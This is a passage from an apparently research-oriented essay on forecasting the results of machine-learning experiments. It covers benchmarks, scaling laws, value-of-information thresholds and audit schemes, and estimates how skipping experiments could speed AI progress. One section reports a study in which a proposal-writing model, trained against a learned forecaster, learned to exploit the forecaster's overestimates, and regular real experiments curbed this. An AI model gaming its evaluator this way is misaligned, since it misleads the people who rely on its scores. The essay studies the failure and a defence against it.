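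The tests within a single set-up may overstate how well anyone could predict the results of a new idea, because the same team produced both the records and the test cases. On the 100-million-parameter model, the same copying method reached a rank correlation of 0.78, which suggests that many test cases closely resembled experiments in the records. A researcher trying something unlike any earlier experiment would get less help from those records.

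### TasteVal's prediction test

*TasteVal*, by Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, includes forecasts of experiments in longer research projects. It has eight research tasks, including choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. In each attempt, a person or model acts as the researcher and designs experiments without writing code. The same AI agent implements them in every attempt, using a single H100, and reports the results. The researcher can run one experiment at a time, for up to 40 hours of computing in total, and must finish within 120 hours.

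The benchmark is mainly for comparing how much compute models and human experts need to reach the same score. For the prediction test, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four of its tasks. A model read each experiment's description, along with the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt, and predicted the new experiment's score.

They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that attempt, so an error of 1 is as large as a typical step from one experiment to the next. They capped errors at 2 so that a few terrible predictions wouldn't dominate the average. For comparison, naively predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting that it will equal the best so far gives 0.561.

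Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the noise floor by rerunning 24 of the experiments nine times each with new seeds. Even a forecaster who knew the true average score of every experiment would have an error of about 0.211. The best models have an error of about 0.41, halfway between the last-score method's error and this floor. They have closed about 43% of the gap between the better of the two naive methods and the floor.

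The real floor must be higher, because the coding agent can implement the same description in different ways and the repeats didn't include that variation. The models may therefore be closer to the limit than they appear. The error has fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

The sample leaves out experiments that failed and any whose description mentioned an earlier experiment. The second filter removes follow-ups, which make up much of research, and it isn't clear whether they are easier or harder to predict. The test also had no human forecasters. In the main benchmark, the best human researchers first measured the variation between repeats and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. This gave them one advantage over Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed and so was more likely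 to treat noise as a result.

### Knowing which predictions to trust

A forecaster who is often wrong can still be useful if they can tell which predictions are likely to be right. The clearest evidence for this comes from outside machine learning. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts in the relevant subfields answered about 20% correctly, and 15 language models scored between 14% and 26%.

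The experts and the models also rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how well a forecaster can tell which results are predictable. Suppose an expert rates 20 of 100 experiments as feasible to predict and the other 80 as infeasible, then predicts 80% of the first group and 5% of the second correctly. The expert gets 20 right in total, the same as a model that is right 20% of the time on every kind of question. If each forecaster's 20 most confident predictions are used in place of running the experiments, four of the expert's will be wrong, compared with about 16 of the model's.

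The models were more accurate on the questions that experts had rated as feasible, so the questions did differ in difficulty, but the models couldn't identify which ones were feasible. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at this. The low overall scores also reflect the choice of questions. They came from new papers, which tend to report results that weren't obvious, and 60% of them required a number or a written answer instead of a choice from a list.

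In machine learning, the evidence on whether models' confidence in their predictions is reliable is mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that their models were right more often when they reported more confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models that learned to compare research ideas better than much larger models without that training, but were overconfident. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a small model to predict what a machine-learning program would print, along with a confidence score. Their research agent actually runs a program only when the confidence is low. Its average results were up to 22% better than those of the same agent without predictions, and it used less computing. The confidence scores must therefore have been somewhat informative, at least for that kind of program.

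### Small runs as forecasts of large ones

Researchers often avoid a large experiment by running a small version first. The small run's result is a forecast of the large run's result, and researchers can measure its accuracy in the same way.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well small models predict which of two training datasets will produce the better large model. It used 25 datasets and trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. Models were compared by their average score on ten benchmarks. For about 80% of dataset pairs, the dataset that produced the better 150-million-parameter model also produced the better billion-parameter model. Training the smaller model takes about 2% of the compute, because the amount of training data also grew with model size.

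How accurately researchers can predict a result depends on what they are predicting. They could use very small models to predict which training dataset would lead to better scores on a set of easy science questions, but for a set of yes-or-no reading questions, almost no run smaller than the full-sized one was useful. Some prediction errors also come from noise, since the scores of billion-parameter models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

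Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes instead of comparing models at one size. None made better decisions for the same amount of compute. These methods rely on *scaling laws*, formulas that describe how performance changes as models grow. A common one for the loss is

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other values from small runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became.

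Scaling laws predict the loss on held-out text fairly well, but they predict scores on particular tasks much less well. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

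The 61% figure is not the rate at which forecasts fail, because Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the curves after seeing them, and nobody had made forecasts. A forecaster might correctly predict that performance on a task with no trend will stay about the same. A task's category also depends on how researchers set up the experiment. Performance on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used the questions in a different format and trained its models differently.

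Newer work suggests that some of the unpredictability comes from careless small experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on a model with 268 million. The small models were very sensitive to their hyperparameters. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 hyperparameter combinations at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations there was a rough one, and with 256 its predictions were accurate. A researcher who tried 16 would have concluded that the larger model's loss was unpredictable, when the problem was poor tuning.

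Even with tuning, small runs can't precisely measure E, and a comparison of two designs far beyond the sizes in the data depends mainly on their values of E. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, separate samples of 128 runs per size agreed closely near the sizes in the data but gave very different values of E.

The team tested its approach on a question that the field had taken nearly three years to settle, about where to put the layers that rescale the numbers passing through a Transformer. Runs with at most 134 million parameters favoured the arrangement that researchers now use, but the fitted curves alone were ambiguous. The older arrangement would eventually overtake the modern one if each had its own value of E, but the modern one would stay ahead if they shared a value. The team chose the modern arrangement partly because the older one was harder to tune. That is a reasonable argument, but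 it may have been easier to accept because the team already knew the answer.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues also warn that their method works only when the training data stay the same. Two models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities. *DataDecide*'s 80% is useful here because it concerns choices between training datasets and compares benchmark scores directly.

### The results as surprise rates

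The table below shows how often each forecast was wrong. Most of these tests have no published breakdown by confidence, so the error rates include errors that would hardly have surprised the forecaster.

| Test | Forecaster | What counts as a surprise | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs | Majority of five experts | The other idea wins | 51% |
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs | Fine-tuned system | The other idea wins | 36% |
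| Wen and colleagues, 1,585 pairs | Fine-tuned system | The other idea wins | 23% |
| Zheng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | The other program wins | 38.5% |
| Bansal and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | The score moves in the opposite direction | 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, no records | Two changes finish in the opposite order | About 32% (converted from rank correlation) |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, with records | Two changes finish in the opposite order | About 21% (converted from rank correlation) |
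| *TasteVal* | Best models | No cut-off, so no rate | Average error about 0.41, with a noise floor of at least 0.21 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Experts, most feasible questions | The answer is wrong | About 20% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Experts, least feasible questions | The answer is wrong | About 95% |
| Magnusson and colleagues | Models with 150 million parameters | The other dataset wins at 1 billion | About 20% |
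| Lourie, Hu and Cho | None | The task has no smooth trend | 61% (not a forecast error) |

Much of the difference between these rates comes from the choice of cases. A calibrated forecaster's predictions might have a correlation of 0.7 with the outcomes, about the same as Opus 5.5's. If the effects follow a bell curve and changes are as likely to help as to hurt, this forecaster will get the direction wrong about 25% of the time. If instead only 3% of changes help, as in Karpathy's log, an equally skilled forecaster will be wrong about 3% of the time, because almost every experiment has the same result.

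It also matters how close the options are. Two ideas from the same conference paper were both good enough for somebody to test seriously, and the difference between them may be small. Half of the changes in the test by Bansal and colleagues were meant to do harm, so many of them were easier to judge. *SciPredict* has the highest rate partly because most of its questions have far more than two possible answers.

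The experts in the test by Wen and colleagues had a summary and about nine minutes per pair, while Opus 5 could read up to several hundred records from the same set-up. None of these tests gave human experts a comparable set of records, so the 51% is a poor estimate of how often researchers are surprised by experiments in a project they have worked on for months.

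## When is it reasonable to skip an experiment?

A team deciding whether to wait for an experiment's result needs to know how likely its forecast is to lead to a wrong choice and how much harm that choice would do. A forecast that is often wrong can still replace a slow experiment if mistakes do little harm, but even a very accurate one may not be good enough if a single mistake would waste months.

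### The skipping threshold

Decision theorists call the benefit of learning something before making a choice the *value of information*. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) developed the mathematics, and later in the 1960s Ronald Howard defined the value as the most one should pay for the information. Information has value in this sense only if it might change the choice. If a team would adopt a new learning rate regardless of the experiment's result, the experiment has no value for that decision, even if the result is surprising.

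*How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide to developing medical tests, describes the expected cost of uncertainty as the chance that a decision is wrong combined with the consequences of getting it wrong. Let q be the probability of a decision-changing surprise, L the average loss from the wrong choice, and c the cost of running the experiment. Skipping is better on average when

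q × L < c, or equivalently q < c / L

Suppose an experiment would take two days, and a wrong choice would waste 60 days because the team would build on it and later have to redo the work. Skipping the experiment saves time on average if q, the probability that the choice is wrong, is below 2/60, or 3.3%. Skipping saves two days, and the average loss is 0.6 days if q is 1% and three days if q is 5%.

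An example in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows why the probability alone isn't enough. One department of a company can do nothing or accept an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. Another can take a certain $1,000 or accept a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. Managers who care only about the average payoff would gamble in the second department and have no preference in the first.

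If the first manager plans to do nothing, learning the outcome in advance is worth $500, because it would change the choice half the time and gain $1,000 each time. In the second department, it would change the choice only 10% of the time, but each change would turn a $2,000 loss into a $1,000 gain, so the information is worth $300. That is three-fifths as much, even though a surprise is only a fifth as likely. If the managers dislike risk enough, the information is worth more in the second department than in the first. So the simple threshold applies only to teams that care about average losses.

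The threshold also assumes that the experiment gives the right answer. If noise hides half the wrong choices, the experiment prevents only half as much loss, and the threshold doubles to 6.7%.

The probability of being wrong and the harm from being wrong are often linked too. Suppose a team expects a change to worsen the validation loss by 0.01, and its uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. The change has a 16% chance of helping, but the average improvement in those cases would be only about 0.005. Knowing the answer would therefore improve the loss by just 0.0008 on average. A team that multiplied 16% by the harm from a serious mistake would run far too many experiments of this kind.

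The delay an experiment causes counts against running it. In *A value of information framework*, Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) studied regulators who must decide whether to restrict a chemical. People may remain exposed while a regulator waits for a test. In the paper's illustrative cases, speed greatly affected a test's value, even when the faster test reduced uncertainty by less. Hagiwara and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis which found that lifetime tests on rodents were not worth the cost for most chemicals.

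One kind of regulator weighs the costs of regulation against the benefits to health, and can always make a choice with the information available. Another acts only when nearly all of the plausible range for the risk lies on one side of a fixed limit, and otherwise asks for more data. A research team that insists on 95% confidence before every choice is like the second regulator, and will run some experiments that cost more than the mistakes they prevent.

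### From experiments to decisions

Most forecasting tests report errors per experiment, but a team may run several experiments before making one decision. Suppose a decision depends on ten independent runs, each with a 5% chance of a surprise, and one surprise in ten would change the choice. Each run then has a 0.5% chance of a decision-changing surprise, and the chance of at least one among the ten is

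1 − (1 − 0.005)^10 ≈ 4.9%

This team would have a 40% chance of at least one surprise of any kind, but it would seldom need to change its plans.

Whether the team should wait depends on how the runs are scheduled. Each run takes two days and, considered alone, would prevent an average loss of 0.5% × 60 = 0.3 days, so a team that applied the threshold to one run at a time would skip all ten. But if the ten runs can take place in parallel, the team waits two days in total and prevents an average loss of 2.9 days, so waiting is worthwhile. If each run has to follow the previous one, the team would wait 20 days, and skipping is better. Running in parallel saves time but no compute, so it helps less if the team is short of chips.

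The 4.9% figure also depends on surprises being independent. Experiments that share an assumption, as Lu's did, tend to produce surprises together. If either all ten runs surprised the team or none did, only 0.5% of decisions would change.

### Chains of skipped steps

Errors accumulate when each step builds on the one before. If every skipped experiment carries a 2% chance of a decision-changing error, 50 skipped steps contain at least one with probability

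1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

At 0.5% per step, the figure is 22%. A 2% rate can meet the threshold for skipping a single experiment and still make a long chain unreliable. The team can limit the damage with occasional checks, such as training a model with the whole recipe so far and comparing it with the last version known to work.

The best interval between checks balances two costs. Let a check take as long as C ordinary steps, let q be the chance of an error per step, and let the team check after every n steps. Checking then costs C/n per step. An error occurs, on average, about halfway between two checks, so it wastes about n/2 steps of later work, which comes to qn/2 per step. The total is

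C/n + qn/2

This is smallest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

n = √(2C/q)

The table assumes that a check takes as long as four steps. The last column shows the share of the team's time spent on steps it eventually keeps, rather than on checks or wasted work.

| Chance of error per step | Chance of an error in 50 steps | Best spacing, in steps | Time spent on work that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
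| 8% | 98% | 10 | 46% |
| 2% | 64% | 20 | 68% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 40 | 82% |
| 0.125% | 6% | 80 | 91% |

Because of the square root, a fourfold lower error rate only doubles the spacing between checks, so a team whose forecasts improve greatly will still need to check fairly often. The square root also reduces the effect of misjudging the rate. A team that believes its error rate is 0.5% when it is really 2% will check every 40 steps instead of every 20. By the formula, that raises the combined effort spent on checks and wasted work by only 25%. A rough estimate of the surprise rate is therefore good enough for choosing the interval.

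Engineers use the same formula for long computations on machines that sometimes fail. The program saves its progress at intervals and restarts from the last save after a crash. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) considers errors that nobody notices at first, which are more like a bad research decision. An earlier paper had concluded that slow detection called for longer intervals, but the 2013 paper proves that the best interval is still approximately the same, as long as operators can trace when the error happened.

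Tracing an error may be harder in research. If a check shows only that something went wrong since the previous check, the team may have to discard all the work done in between. The best spacing between checks then falls to √(C/q), or about 14 steps at the 2% rate and 28 at the 0.5% rate.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, that an error ruins everything built on it, and that a check catches every error. The last assumption is doubtful, because several good changes can hide a bad one when the team tests them together. In Prime Intellect's speed contest, Claude Code kept harmful components in its recipe for a while, and checks on the whole recipe would not have exposed them because the overall score kept improving.

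### Continuing while the experiment runs

A team can start an experiment instead of skipping it, assume that the forecast is right, and go on to the next step while the experiment runs. If the result contradicts the forecast, the team discards the work it did in the meantime. Computer processors do something similar when they guess which part of a program comes next and start running it early.

With the two-day run and the 60-day loss, the average delay under each policy is as follows.

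| Chance of a decision-changing surprise | Wait | Skip | Continue while it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 0.6 days | 0.02 days |
| 5% | 2 days | 3 days | 0.1 days |
| 20% | 2 days | 12 days | 0.4 days |

Continuing causes the least delay in every row, because a wrong forecast wastes at most two days of work, while skipping the experiment would leave the error in place for much longer. Even a forecaster who is wrong 20% of the time saves most of the waiting. Many of the error rates measured for the language models are around 20%, and only some of their errors would change a decision.

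The disadvantage of continuing before results arrive is that it uses at least as much compute as waiting, and usually more. Suppose a team starts ten experiments before the first result arrives, and each makes sense only if all the earlier forecasts were right. If each forecast has a 5% chance of failing in a way that changes the plan, the team will waste about 20% of the runs on average. With a chain of 100 experiments, it will waste about 80%. Compute therefore limits how far ahead of its results a team can usefully work.

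Skipping an experiment makes sense when chips are scarcer than time, since the team can use the chips for an experiment whose result is less certain. Going ahead before a result is in is a poor choice when the next step is expensive or can't be undone. Hugging Face's team could have started another small ablation before the last one finished without risking much compute, but not the main SmolLM3 run.

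### When a few results carry most of the value

A team that estimates L from its typical mistakes could get the threshold badly wrong, because a few results may be worth more than all the others combined. In that case, the rare surprises are the ones the team most wants to find.

*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies how a company should divide a limited number of users among tests of many ideas. In its model, each idea has an unknown true value, and a test gives a noisy estimate that becomes more precise with more users. The company then adopts every idea whose expected value is positive given the test result.

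The best strategy depends on the *tails* of the distribution, meaning how common extremely good or bad ideas are. With thin tails, most ideas have similar effects and a small test is too noisy to change the company's decision, so the company should run a few large tests. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) notes that with thin tails and few enough users, the best plan is to put every user in a single test. With very fat tails, most of the value comes from a few enormous successes, which even a small test can detect, so the company should test many more ideas with fewer users each.

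Suppose that, for large effects, the probability of an effect bigger than s is proportional to s^−α. Many small tests are then better than a few large ones when α is below 3. An early draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), estimated α from about 1,500 experiments at Bing and got 1.15 for the main measure of whether searches succeed. At that value, effects ten times as large are only about 14 times as rare. The effects in each tenfold range of size therefore add up to about 70% of the total for the range below it, compared with only 1% if α were 3.

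According to a later draft quoted in the newsletter post *The inequality of A/B testing*, the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's historical gains. The average idea was slightly harmful. A forecaster who dismissed every proposal would have been right about most of them but missed all the gains.

Bing's engineers proposed about a thousand ideas a year, and the company chose which ones to test. The 2018 draft estimated that testing 20% more ideas, with fewer users per test, would raise expected profit by 18.5%. It said Bing could find the extra ideas by no longer filtering them before the test. The later draft estimated the gain in productivity at 17%. This calculation assumes the extra ideas would be as good as those already tested. If the people who filtered them had any skill, the real gain would be smaller.

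A team that has recorded few surprises can set its threshold for skipping experiments too high. Suppose missing a decision-changing surprise loses 60 days in 98 of every 100 cases and 3,000 days in the other two. The average loss is then 119 days, so skipping a two-day run is reasonable only if the chance of such a surprise is below 1.7%, compared with 3.3% if every loss were 60 days. But a team that had recorded only 20 such surprises would have a 67% chance of having seen none of the large losses. In that case, it would probably use 60 days as the loss and skip experiments it should run.

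It isn't clear how well the Bing estimates apply to deep learning. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, also cite evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay, but those are websites too. Even at Bing, the two measures of long-run use had thinner tails (α around 4), so large tests were better for judging effects on them. The effects of changes to a mature training recipe might be distributed like those two measures or like Bing's fatter-tailed ones.

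Fat tails favour short, small tests of many ideas over running every experiment at full size. Even at the higher noise level given earlier, an improvement of 0.05 in loss would be obvious from a single pair of runs. A five-minute run could therefore rule out a large immediate gain, though it would miss an idea that needs careful tuning or works only in large models.

Fat tails also change how a team should treat the results. The earlier formula for how first results shrink assumes that effects follow a bell curve, and it shrinks every result by the same proportion. Azevedo and colleagues explain in the 2019 paper that when the tails are fat, a team should shrink small gains heavily and outliers very little, because an enormous measured effect is more likely to be real than lucky. A team that dismissed every extreme result as noise would lose the main benefit of running many small tests.

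### Learning from experiments nobody ran

A team that skips an experiment doesn't find out whether its forecast was right, though some errors may emerge later. If the team adopts a harmful change without testing it, the next check may show a disappointing score. But if it rejects a good idea, nothing in its later work will reveal the mistake, so its records will contain few such mistakes even if it makes them often.

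A team that skips experiments when it trusts its forecasts loses the results it needs to check those forecasts. The experiments it does run can't fill this gap, because they are mostly ones whose outcomes it felt unsure about.

A team can solve this with an *audit*, in which it runs a random sample of the experiments it had planned to skip. The team records its forecast and intended decision before each experiment, then counts how often the result would have changed that decision. It can carry on with its other work without waiting for the results.

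Suppose n audits reveal no decision-changing surprise. If the true rate were q, the chance of that would be (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the audits leave plausible, with 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no surprises in 600 audits, the bound is about 0.5%. A single surprise would raise it to about 0.8%. A team that only needs to know whether its rate is below the 3.3% threshold can stop after about 90 audits without a surprise. Long chains of skipped steps require a lower rate, and therefore more audits.

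If the team audits 5% of the experiments it skips, it will reach 600 audits after skipping 12,000. That is practical for an automated system running five-minute experiments, but a small group with one-week runs might never reach 600.

The team has to choose at random which forecasts to audit. If it audits only the forecasts it has begun to doubt, it will probably overestimate how often its forecasts are wrong, and if it audits only the cheapest experiments, it may learn nothing about the expensive ones. The bound also applies only to the mix of experiments the team was skipping at the time. If the team switches to a new kind of model or a different forecaster, the old audits become much weaker evidence.

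A low surprise rate doesn't limit how much a team can lose by skipping experiments. Six hundred audits without a surprise are compatible with one skipped experiment in 200 being a missed success worth 1,000 days. Skipping would then save two days per experiment but lose an average of five. A team can reduce this problem by auditing high-stakes forecasts more often. If it audits one in five of those and one in 50 of the rest, it can still estimate the overall surprise rate by counting each surprise in the first group as five and each surprise in the second as 50.

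### Proposals that exploit the forecaster

Forecasts can also become less accurate because people or AI systems use them to choose what to propose. If they pick the ideas with the highest predicted gains, they will tend to pick those whose gains the forecaster has overestimated. The effect is stronger if they learn from the forecasts and adjust their proposals to get higher predicted gains.

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose better training recipes for small language models. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many proposals and learns to produce more of the kind that score well. They calculated that scoring proposals with real experiments could require 25,600 training runs and cost over $16 million. Instead, another model, GPT-6 Sol, predicted each proposal's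 gain after reading records of real experiments.

In one version of the system, the forecaster had the same 100 records throughout. In the other, called LM2LM, the team paused several times to run some of the forecaster's highest-rated proposals and added the results to the records. The first three pauses added 100 real experiments in total. To measure accuracy, the team also ran each version's proposals for 60 test cases and counted how often the forecaster had ranked two proposals for the same case correctly, which guessing would do half the time.

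With fixed records, the forecaster's accuracy fell from 72% early in training to 37% at the end. This was worse than random, so the system was learning to prefer worse proposals. With updated records, accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. The two systems made different proposals, which could explain part of the difference, so Lin and colleagues also had the forecaster judge LM2LM's final proposals using only the original 100 records. It ranked 44% of the pairs correctly, compared with 61% with the new results.

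One example of this failure involved changing the number of tokens that NanoChat models processed before each parameter update. The original records contained no example of this change, and the forecaster wrongly predicted that it would help. When the records stayed fixed, the share of NanoChat proposals that included the change rose from about 30% to 79%. In LM2LM, the first batch of real experiments tested the change seven times, and it made the model worse in five. The forecaster then reversed its prediction, and the share eventually fell to 8%.

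Relatively few real experiments were enough to prevent the collapse. Between two points in training, LM2LM used predictions to score more than 14,000 proposals and added only 69 real results. But the predictions were not accurate enough to replace a final test. On a standard language model, which predicts one token at a time, 39% of the trained system's proposals made the model worse, down from 70% before training.

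Lin and colleagues checked the proposals with the highest predicted gains, so LM2LM's checks are not random audits. When they instead chose the same number of experiments at random, the resulting proposals improved the standard models by an average of 0.011 bits per byte, compared with 0.017 when they ran the top-rated ones. The first random batch included no test of the harmful NanoChat change. It did include another change that happened to work well in one setting, which led the forecaster to overrate it elsewhere. Each batch had only a few dozen experiments, so another random draw might have done better or worse.

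Running the top-rated proposals is a good way to find the overestimates that training is about to exploit. It can't measure how often the forecaster is wrong overall, because top-rated proposals aren't representative of the rest. It will also usually miss good ideas that the forecaster rates poorly. A random audit can find both overestimates and underestimates, though it needs many more experiments to find rare errors.

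## How much time could skipping experiments save during a takeoff?

Faster thinking saves little time if researchers still wait for every result. Suppose a project spends 70% of its time waiting for experiments and 30% on thinking and coding. If AI researchers think and code 30 times as fast, the 30% shrinks to 1% of the original time, but the waiting still takes 70%. The project finishes only 1.4 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast researchers, it would finish only 1.43 times as fast, so any larger speedup has to come from waiting less.

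| Share of waits skipped | Rework, as a share of the original time | Total time, as a share of the original | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | None | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 90% | None | 8% | 12.5 times |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 5.6 times |

The surprise rate affects both of the first two columns. Researchers who are seldom surprised can skip more waits, and when a skipped experiment would have changed a decision, they lose time correcting the mistake. Let f be the share of waits skipped, q the chance of a decision-changing surprise in each skipped experiment, and k the time a mistake costs, measured in waits. If all experiments take equally long,

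rework = 0.7 × f × q × k

In the earlier example of a two-day experiment and a 60-day loss, k is 30. But 60 days is how long the lost work would take to redo at human speed. Researchers who work 12.5 times as fast could redo it in about five days, unless the mistake ruined something slow to redo, such as a long training run. The next table shows the speed-up with 90% of waits skipped.

| Chance of a decision-changing surprise | Each mistake costs 60 days | Each mistake costs 5 days |
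|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1 times | 12.3 times |
| 0.5% | 5.7 times | 11.4 times |
| 1% | 3.7 times | 10.4 times |
| 3.3% | 1.4 times | 7.5 times |
| 10% | 0.5 times (slower than before) | 4.2 times |

At a surprise rate of 3.3%, the skipping threshold for a 60-day loss, skipping experiments saves no time. If each mistake loses only five days, the same surprise rate still allows a large speed-up. So a fast team can tolerate more surprises than a slow one, as long as it can fix its mistakes by thinking instead of running long jobs.

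Continuing to work while experiments run would also remove most of the waiting, but it saves no compute. A team that finished in 8% of the original time this way would need its chips to do 12.5 times as much work per day, which isn't possible if they are already busy. A company in that position could speed up by running fewer experiments per project, but skipping 90% of them would let the same chips support at most ten times as many projects.

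### What AI researchers expect

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company. Each copy would have that person's skills and think 30 times as fast, and compute would keep growing at its recent rate. According to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the interviewees thought AI progress might then be 2 to 20 times faster. In the 70% example, ignoring rework, a twofold speed-up requires skipping 30% of the waits, and a twentyfold speed-up 94%.

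Most of the five researchers said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. They disagreed about how far better thinking could reduce it. The last two columns below show how much faster each thought the experimental part of a project would go.

| Researcher | Overall progress | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times faster | 15% faster | 5% faster |
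| 2 | About 3.3 times | Less than from removing all bugs | More than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | A "massive" gain, with no figure |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 10% to 15% faster | 15% to 20% faster |

Researcher 4 expected three years' worth of progress to come ten times as fast, but ten years' worth to come only about three times as fast. This fits the sceptic's argument that ideas get harder to find. Researcher 5 instead expected the speed-up to grow from three times to between five and ten.

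One of the five argued that good researchers already choose experiments well and that studying past experiments gives limited guidance. Later evidence counts against the second claim, since records of earlier experiments greatly improved the forecasts that Wang and colleagues tested. The scenario also leaves out any gain from better judgement, because the copies have the same skills as the people they replace. The sample was small and came from the interviewers' professional networks, so the range of 2 to 20 mainly shows how much informed people disagreed.

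### The production-function argument

Economists use a *production function* to describe how much output a given mixture of inputs yields. In the Forethought essay on compute bottlenecks, Davidson applies a common one to AI research. The inputs are compute, C, and thinking, L, which economists call labour. Both are measured relative to today's amounts, and the output is the pace of progress in AI software:

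pace = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve, and the limit is tighter the further ρ is below zero. With compute fixed at 1 and unlimited labour, L^ρ falls to zero. If ρ is −0.2, the pace is then

(½)^(1/−0.2) = 2⁵ = 32

Without more compute, progress could then be at most 32 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers there were. The table compares this limit with the pace of progress if labour grows 900-fold, as in the interviews (30 copies, each 30 times as fast).

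| ρ | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Pace with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 4.8 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 10 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 17 times |
| 0 | No ceiling | 30 times |

Researchers at Epoch AI, arguing the sceptic's side, used −0.4, a figure from a study of American manufacturing. Davidson reports that estimates from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, but thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The manufacturing studies measured the effect of adding workers to a factory, not of making workers smarter or faster. The ratio of labour to capital in those studies also changed by only about a factor of two, whereas in a takeoff it could change by a factor of thousands.

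Davidson's most relevant objection for forecasting is that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and those need more compute as the models grow. Davidson answers that the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past decade, yet progress in algorithms did not slow.

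Davidson's argument for rejecting most of the economic estimates is weaker. It relies on the judgement that a maximum speed-up below 10 seems implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. That judgement draws on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant thinking could do, so it mostly restates the optimistic view in the dispute. Davidson cautiously concludes that there is a 10% to 40% chance that software could improve at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

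The surprise rate isn't in the formula, but it helps determine ρ. If researchers can predict most results, they can replace many experiments with thought, which raises ρ towards zero or above it. If they can't, extra thinking only adds to the queue of experiments.

### Two conflicting estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour replaces compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek by looking at how the companies' mix of the two changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They had only 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year.

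They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which compute per worker rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. A value above 1 means compute and labor replace each other easily. In Davidson's formula, the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ).

The first version of the analysis found an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that compute puts no ceiling on the speed of progress. The second version replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. These experiments have become more expensive because the models have grown so fast. The second version found an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers don't speed up progress at all unless the company can also run more large experiments.

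The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute, from 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company and year. This in effect fixes the number of large experiments, which is the quantity that matters in the second version. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

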